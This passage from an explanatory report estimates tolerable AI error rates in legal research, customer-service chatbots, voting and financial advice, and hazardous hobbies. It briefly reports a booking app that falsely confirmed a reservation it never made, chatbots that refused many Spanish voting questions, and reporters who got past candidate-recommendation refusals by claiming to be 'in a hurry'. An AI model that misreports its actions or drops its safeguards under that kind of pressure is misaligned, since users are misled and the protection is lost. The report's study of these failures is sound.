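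The limit of zero applies to what a lawyer files. A draft can contain far more errors, provided someone finds them before filing. The table uses the invented legal figures from earlier, with a correct answer worth 200 and an uncaught error costing 20,000. It assumes that each answer relies on a single case and ignores the cost of checking.

| Error in the draft | Who or what checks | Catch rate | Break-even rate |
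|---|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A lawyer who looks it up | 99% | 50% |
| The case is real but doesn't support the claim | An AI checker | 83% | 5.6% |
| The same | A lawyer who skims the case | 50% | 2% |
| The answer leaves out a case that helps the other side | Nobody | 0% | 1% |

The 83% catch rate comes from a test by Liu and colleagues, and the other catch rates are hypothetical. Invented cases have the loosest limit in drafts because it is easy to check whether a case exists. People without a lawyer may find this check harder, since many can't afford a commercial legal database.

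Checking that a cited case exists catches only the simplest kind of error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation isn't enough to make a claim reliable, because the authority must also support the claim in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. Looking up cases also won't reveal invented facts. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

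### The Stanford study of legal research tools

The best-known error rates for legal research tools date from spring 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's products. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three tools while vendors were claiming to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. All three tools search a legal database, then use a language model to answer from the documents found.

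The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

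An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides for lawyers, also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to 62%. Nearly half of its complete answers therefore contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

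Checking that a cited case exists would miss many of these errors. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case by another judge. Westlaw's tool several times stated the opposite of what a court had decided. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, and poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's.

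#### What the vendors said

The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product, telling LawNext that it wasn't meant for research into cases and statutes. The researchers replied that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed far fewer hallucinations, that the study defined "hallucination" broadly, and that a newer version of its tool had since come out.

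Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added the Westlaw results. The company had been partly right, since the Westlaw tool gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. LawNext's *In redo of its study, Stanford finds Westlaw's AI hallucinates* (2024) reports the researchers' explanation that longer answers have more room for mistakes. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI 219. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, answers of Westlaw's length would have contained a hallucination about 26% of the time. Length could explain roughly half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% and Westlaw's 33%.

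In an article that Practice Source republished, Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, based on how customers use the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 42%, because the Stanford questions were deliberately challenging, and Magesh and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often the tools go wrong in ordinary use. But LLRX quotes a critic who points out that the vendors relied on unpublished internal data, so outsiders couldn't check the 90%.

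The objection to the definition is less convincing. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document. A lawyer can hardly rely on that promise after *Farris*, because the brief in that case also cited real authorities.

### What newer tests show

Newer public tests, including the Vals AI comparison with lawyers, mostly leave out the biggest vendors. Other recent evidence is mainly about general chatbots and systems that researchers built themselves.

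Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate, and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. To keep that chance to 1%, only about 1 citation in 2,000 could be false.

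These rates are also a minimum, because a citation counted as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. Models released since GPT-5.1 may do better, but a law firm shouldn't assume that an upgrade will reduce this kind of error. The newer models in the test also cited more cases per document than the older ones, which gives lawyers more to check.

Searching a legal source reduces errors, but the error rate still depends on the question. The best system tested by Das and colleagues made a faulty claim in 8.3% of its answers about a national civil code in French, compared with 20.1% for EU data protection law. The worst systems made a faulty claim in nearly half of their answers. Questions with a false premise caused many errors, whereas the Stanford researchers had found that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected such premises. Das and colleagues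 also found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer errors than those written from an ordinary citizen's, so people without legal training, who most need a reliable answer, may be less likely to get one.

#### When no case fits

Lawyers often search for a case that supports their argument when there isn't one. Demir tested what AI models do in that situation. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion that cited another case, and asked which of several *holdings*, or legal conclusions, the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of them, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from a different case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

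Six language models still chose a holding for 38% to 86% of these questions. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding only 30% of the time, but it answered "none" to 26% of the questions that had a correct holding.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second model agreed, this fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions that a person would have to review even though the right holding was among the choices rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 100 questions, that is 9 fewer wrong citations for about 10 more unnecessary reviews, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review.

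If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as having a person review a question, the best approach for most pairs of models is to send more than half of the questions to a person, which reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less. A law firm might well consider a wrong citation even worse than that, and a tool like this would then save it less than half of the checking.

AI can also check the citations in a finished brief. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5, with access to legal databases, look for them. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall and 83.2% of the cases where a real decision didn't support the claim, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Judging from the published scores, only about four in ten of its flags were correct, even though about a quarter of the citations contained an error. In ordinary briefs, where errors should be rarer, an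 even larger share of the flags would be false alarms. The system also found several real mistakes in briefs from before language models, so the human error rate for citations in general was never zero.

### Why court cases can't be turned into an error rate

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

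The count for the fourth quarter was only 117, but it will probably rise a good deal because the quarter still had more than five weeks to run and some cases enter the database late. On 19 October, Demir found 1,264 cases from 2026 in the database. By late November, it had 1,273 from the first three quarters alone, so at least nine of those were added after 19 October.

An error rate needs a denominator, and nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. If there were 100,000 in the third quarter, 376 cases would be about 0.4% of them, but if there were a million, it would be 0.04%. The trend is just as uncertain, because if the use of AI had doubled since the first quarter, the number of cases per AI-written filing would have fallen by 59%, not 19%. The count could also fall without any change in accuracy, for instance if judges became less inclined to mention false citations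 in their decisions.

The numerator is incomplete too, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. In 933 of the 2,203 cases that Demir counted (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support. Such errors are harder to spot than citations of nonexistent cases, and reviewers miss many errors even when looking for them, so the true share is probably higher.

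Some lists also include cases in which nobody has established that AI was involved. Newsroom America reports that Axis Intelligence put *State v. Smith* in its tracker of AI incidents, although the lawyer had denied using AI and the court hadn't found that she used it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) openly mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. Of its 100 entries, 64% involve people representing themselves and 18% lawyers. Lee, a barrister, warns that this doesn't show which group makes more errors. That would depend on how many filings each group produces with AI and how closely judges look at them.

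Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but still considers it significant. Charlotin may well be right that few filings lead to a decision about false citations, but many errors could still go unnoticed. The rarity of such cases also doesn't help a client who loses an appeal over a false citation.

### The AI law firm that can't cite cases

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, up to the trial. The SRA expected it to be "the first of many", and its chief executive argued that AI could make legal help affordable for people and small businesses that struggle to get any.

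The SRA announced no maximum error rate. It looked instead at how the firm checks its work, protects confidential information and avoids conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. The system takes each step only after the client approves it, and the firm supervises claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance.

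The client's approval is a better check on some errors than on others. A builder who is owed £3,000 will probably notice if the claim says £300 or names the wrong customer, but is unlikely to notice if it relies on the wrong legal rule. The ban on case law removes one source of such errors, and the solicitors are accountable for the rest.

### A ceiling, a ban or liability

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 debt claims a year. If it is allowed to cite cases, 200 of the claims contain an invented or misused case and another 100 contain a wrong amount, for a total error rate of 3%.

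Banning citations to case law would cut the error rate to 1% without anyone having to measure it first. The ban makes sense for small debt claims, which often don't need case law because the dispute is usually about whether someone has paid. But it wouldn't prevent wrong amounts, and it would make a legal research tool useless, since the tool is meant to find cases.

A 1% ceiling on errors would let developers choose how to meet it, and would cover wrong amounts as well as wrong cases. But someone has to test the system, and the result applies only to similar work. Testing is feasible for debt claims, which resemble each other, but much harder for legal research, because the mix of questions varies between firms and keeps changing. A ceiling also can't replace the duty to check each citation, because a tool that meets it will still occasionally invent a case.

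Liability doesn't require anyone to predict the errors, and it can compensate the victims. But as with medical malpractice, many errors never lead to a claim. If each wrong amount costs a client £1,000, but only one client in ten notices and gets the money back, the firm has no financial reason to spend more than £100 on preventing an error. Court sanctions have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues cite judges who have imposed heavier penalties because lighter ones weren't deterring lawyers, but courts can't penalise a lawyer whose false citation goes unnoticed.

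Garfield.Law's authorisation combines a ban with liability, and a maximum error rate would be easy to add. If solicitors checked 300 randomly chosen claims and found no serious errors, the firm could show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its claims contain a serious error that solicitors would notice. The SRA could ask for that result before the firm relaxes the closer supervision of its launch phase.

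## What error rates are tolerable in customer service and hobby use?

Most mistakes by customer service chatbots do little harm and are easy to undo. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time, someone makes a wasted trip. But a few cost a customer hundreds of dollars, and courts have begun to decide when the company has to pay.

### The Air Canada case

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page where the policy ruled out such claims. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

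In the small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

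The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate, which is a lower standard than perfection. The airline offered no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Evidence that staff had tested it on 300 fare questions without finding an error would have helped the airline's case. The airline might still have lost, because comparing the chatbot's answer with the linked page would have revealed the mistake.

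A chatbot may also repeat a wrong fare rule to everyone who asks, so the total loss can be far larger than the loss in one case. If 500 bereaved customers a year relied on the rule and each lost as much as Moffatt, together they would lose about C$325,000 a year.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

In June 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves.

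Google said it would challenge the ruling and insisted that most summaries are accurate and that the case concerns isolated errors, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). This may well be true, but accurate summaries benefit the people who search, so a low average error rate doesn't compensate the publishers for the harm of a false accusation.

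Other German courts have since ruled similarly. Schebitz (2026) reports in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* that a court in Aachen issued an interim injunction against false claims about a chief physician in Google's AI Mode. *KI-Chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by a higher regional court in Hamm that companies are responsible for what their customer chatbots say.

A court in Hangzhou, China, reached a different result. In June 2025, a user asked a general chatbot about applying to a university and got wrong information about the university's main campus. The chatbot also promised 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested suing in Hangzhou. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to *AI宣称说错就赔10万元* (Li Qiuling, 2026), the court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise and that its provider is liable only if it is at fault. This provider was not at fault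 because it had clearly warned users about the system's limits and taken reasonable measures to make its answers reliable.

In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (2026), Cai sees a trend towards holding providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. The Hangzhou ruling is compatible with that trend, since the court considered what the provider had done to prevent errors. The facts also differed from those in Moffatt. An airline knows its own fare rules and can check a chatbot against them, whereas the provider of a general chatbot can't check every fact about every university. Customers also have more reason to trust a company about its own refunds than a general chatbot about a university.

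### A limit for each kind of request

Because the consequences of errors vary so much, a company should set separate error limits for different types of request. The table applies the break-even formula to invented values and assumes nobody checks the chatbot's answers. The last column shows how many test questions the chatbot would have to answer without a single error for the company to be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

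| Request | Value of a correct answer | Cost of an error | Break-even rate | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 62 |
| Refund terms | 5 | 650 | 0.8% | 391 |
| Changing a booking or account | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The tolerable error rate for questions about opening hours is fairly low for a mistake that does so little harm, because a correct answer adds little when the website already shows the hours.

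A single average error rate would hide the expensive errors. Suppose 1,000 requests include 700 about opening hours, 250 about refunds and 50 account changes, and the chatbot gets 7, 10 and 1 of them wrong. Its overall error rate is only 1.8%, but it gains 553 on opening hours and loses 5,300 on refunds and 4,755 on account changes. The company should let the chatbot answer questions about opening hours, and either improve it or withdraw it for refunds and account changes. *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, an article by the law firm Foley, recommends a similar division, with the chatbot handling simple questions and staff taking over anything beyond a low-risk threshold.

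Safeguards can loosen the stricter limits. If the chatbot shows each account change to the customer before making it, and customers catch 90% of the mistakes, the break-even rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%. For refunds, the chatbot could display the company's own wording instead of paraphrasing it. The company could also promise to honour whatever the chatbot says about refunds, up to a fixed amount, since without a cap some customers would try to talk the chatbot into very generous promises. The company would then bear the cost of most mistakes, which gives it a reason to count that cost when setting the error limit.

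Chatbots can also report actions that never happened. In May 2026, a diner in the Chinese city of Zhenjiang asked an AI app to book a restaurant table. Zhang Shoukun (2026) reports in *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* that the app confirmed the reservation and told the diner to mention the app's name on arrival. The restaurant didn't accept bookings through the app, which had no way to contact restaurants. When a reporter later tried the same app, it replied that it couldn't make bookings. Ordinary software could prevent false confirmations by allowing a confirmation only when the booking system has returned a reference number.

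### How often do deployed chatbots get it wrong?

Independent measurements of customer service chatbots are hard to find. The Canadian tax agency's chatbot got four of the auditors' six questions wrong, but with so few questions, its true error rate could be anywhere from 22% to 96%. According to Foley, following advice from New York City's chatbot would have broken city and federal laws, but a few bad answers don't show how often it was wrong. Two larger tests of general chatbots, one on voting and one on money, are more informative.

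#### Voting questions

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The test used the exact wording of popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

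The error rate varied widely by service. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services gave equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. Most people probably ask only one chatbot, so the overall average of 13.9% describes few voters' experience.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the test for NPR, the US public radio network. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface and the website and found them similar. The comparison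 was internal, so a retest on the website alone would be better evidence. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response doesn't show how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection seems to be aimed at a separate NPR test, in which reporters pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. It is less convincing against the voting test, whose questions came from real searches.

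These rates look too high for questions about voting deadlines. A chatbot saves a voter only a few minutes, because an official website usually has the answer, but a voter who misses a deadline can permanently lose their vote in that election. If losing a vote is 200 times as bad as saving those minutes is good, the break-even error rate is about 0.5%. The measured rate of potentially misleading answers was almost 12 times as high, although not every misled voter would lose their vote. A chatbot could avoid most of this harm by linking to the election office's page whenever someone asks for a date.

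Declining to answer has drawbacks too, and they may affect some users more than others. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so a voter who doesn't read English might not find the answer in those sources either.

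Some voters' realistic alternative to a chatbot is also worse than an official website. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options at a county office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. This is a good argument for using them to learn about candidates, but a weaker one for using them to check deadlines, because looking up a date doesn't take hours.

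Other tests have produced very different figures. In a study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). By contrast, the nonprofit found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers to all its election questions. The tests used different questions, chatbots and dates, so the gap doesn't show that accuracy improved between them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) did find that answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate, but they were still incomplete and inconsistent. Local rules make accurate answers harder to give because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, voting procedures can differ between counties and change between elections.

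#### Financial questions

In September 2026, the British company Saturn published a test of 18 AI models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages, debt and tax. It asked each question five times. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it benefits if people think public chatbots are unreliable.

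An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a question had eight such requirements and a model met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 43% of the time, which is the average pass rate Saturn found. A human adviser might also fail often by this standard.

Most failures were incomplete answers. Missing figures, limits and deadlines caused 18.4% of failures, and other gaps caused 37.1%. Invented rules caused 6.1%, and outdated rules 2.3%. If each failure belongs to one category, about 32% of all answers failed because something was missing and about 3.5% because the model made up a rule. The 57% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that most answers contained false statements. Some gaps could still be expensive, since a correct explanation of a tax allowance is little use to someone who doesn't know the deadline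 for claiming it.

| Questions or models | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| Easiest questions, with no calculation | 46% |
| Hard questions, with several interacting rules | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5) | 39% |
| Worst free model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 82% |

Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) adds that some models failed 99% of the hard questions.

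The cost of a failure varies as widely in hobby use as in customer service. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes pension advice that could have led to a tax charge of £17,500. If a correct pension answer is worth £50 to someone who can't afford an adviser, and a wrong one costs £17,500, the break-even error rate is about 0.3%. If the average error costs £1,000, the break-even rate rises to 4.8%. The tolerable rate could be much higher for explaining what compound interest is.

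People with little money are more likely to use a free model, so they may get the least accurate answers, and they can least afford any losses that errors cause. A company might reasonably allow its free model a higher error rate than its paid one for film recommendations, but not for questions about pensions.

### Trivia, games and fiction

Someone who asks a chatbot for a chess opening can tolerate far more errors. Bad advice may lose them the game, but they will probably notice it within a few moves. With the invented hobby values from earlier, the break-even rate and the confidence target are both 50%. Errors in most trivia are similarly tolerable. A false claim about which film won an award may start an argument, but it is easy to check.

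An assistant with a 50% error rate would still be a poor one. For trivia, a search engine is often better, which makes a correct AI answer less valuable. Ordinary software can also easily prevent illegal chess moves.

In fiction, an invented detail isn't always an error. A dragon in a story isn't a fabrication in the sense used for medical notes, because nobody relies on it being real. But a novelist who asks when London's first underground railway opened wants a true answer. The assistant therefore has to identify which parts of its text the writer may treat as fact, and avoid inventing anything there.

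### Mushrooms, wiring and diving

In some hobbies, hardly any errors are tolerable, because a mistake can kill and the person may not notice it in time. A forager who eats a death cap usually has no symptoms for six hours or more. A diver who ascends too fast can't undo it at the surface. Someone replacing a light switch may discover that a wire is live only by touching it.

An answer can also be right in one country and deadly in another. In American homes, a black wire is normally live, but in older British wiring, black is neutral and red is live. If an American asks which wire is neutral without saying where they live, a chatbot that gives the answer for older British wiring could endanger them.

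Mushroom apps have been far too inaccurate to rely on when deciding what to eat. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson, McKenzie et al., 2023) tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens from Australia. The best app correctly identified 49% of all the specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. The other two each identified 35% of all the specimens. Newer apps and chatbots may do considerably better, but some of the difficulty comes from photographs that lack identifying features. For example, a death cap has a cup at the base of its stem, which a picker who cuts the stem may leave in the ground.

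The dangerous error for a mushroom identification app is telling someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. Confusing two edible species does no harm, and calling an edible mushroom poisonous only wastes a meal. If a correct identification earns 1 point and the dangerous error loses 100,000, the app can make that error about once in 100,000 identifications. If 1 in 100 of the mushrooms people photograph is dangerous, the app may call at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous mushrooms safe. To show that it meets this limit, testers would need about 3,000 photographs of dangerous mushrooms, and the app could not call any of them safe.

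A developer could instead stop the app from ever saying that a mushroom is safe to eat. The app could still suggest species names to people who enjoy looking at mushrooms, and even a 50% error rate might be acceptable for that. This would work less well for people who want to eat what they find, because they could see the name "chanterelle" and look up whether chanterelles are edible. The app would need to list poisonous lookalikes next to each name and tell users to have an expert examine the whole mushroom before eating it.

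### One assistant for every question

A mushroom app's developer knows what people use it for, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each answer questions about chess, pensions and diving. Their developers could apply one strict error limit to everything, vary the limit by topic, or leave users to judge the answers.

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 are hazardous. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer loses 1 point on an ordinary question and 1,000 on a hazardous one. If the assistant answers everything, it is wrong 10% of the time. If it answers only when nearly certain, it answers 30% of the questions and gets 0.1% of those wrong.

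| Approach | Ordinary questions it declines | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything, and nobody checks | 0 | −1,990 |
| One strict limit for all questions | 6,930 | 2,964 |
| A strict limit for hazardous topics only, recognising 90 of the 100 questions | 0 | 6,929 |
| Answer everything, and users catch half of the hazardous errors | 0 | 3,010 |

The strict limit prevents nearly all the dangerous errors, but it makes the assistant refuse more than two thirds of the harmless questions. Many people would switch to a less cautious product, where the limit wouldn't protect them.

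Varying the limit with the topic gives the best result here, as long as the assistant recognises at least half of the hazardous questions. But the result depends on how much harm a hazardous error is assumed to do. If that harm is counted as 100,000, missing just one of the 100 hazardous questions would make this approach worse than the strict limit. For the deadliest questions, recognising the danger therefore matters more than the exact error limit.

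Hazardous questions can be difficult to recognise. Someone who asks "What is this white mushroom?" may want to draw it or eat it. Giving the wrong closing time for a shop does little harm, but giving the wrong one for a polling station could cause someone to miss their chance to vote. The assistant can ask a follow-up question, such as whether the person plans to eat the mushroom. It can also treat doubtful cases as hazardous, though this will annoy some people who only want to draw.

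Users can also get round rules for particular topics. In NPR's test, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, the reporters overcame most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry", and four of the five then listed candidates. A hurried diver could get past a badly designed safety rule in the same way. Developers should test such rules with impatient users as well as cooperative ones.

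Leaving the judgement to users respects their freedom, and it suits people who know the subject. Unlike a beginner, a mycologist can safely use an app that is wrong half the time, because they treat its suggestions as only a starting point. Randall notes that the wrong financial answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as the correct ones, so people had no clear sign of which to check. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help them much, because it appears above the correct answers too.

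The courts disagree about how much responsibility a warning can shift to users. In Hangzhou, clear warnings helped the provider avoid liability, while in Munich, users' knowledge that AI makes mistakes didn't help Google. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by Zhang Shoukun, suggests a platform's responsibility should depend on how general the model is, how risky the use is and how the company designed the product. She thinks a platform shouldn't be able to blame hallucination if it encouraged unreasonable trust. By that standard, a company that advertised its assistant as a diving instructor would have to meet a much stricter limit on errors than one whose assistant was only asked about diving.

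Developers can also combine the three approaches. They could let users choose how much the AI guesses on trivia and games, but strictly limit guessing on hazardous questions whatever the user's setting. This would sometimes irritate experts, but they are also best able to find the answer elsewhere.
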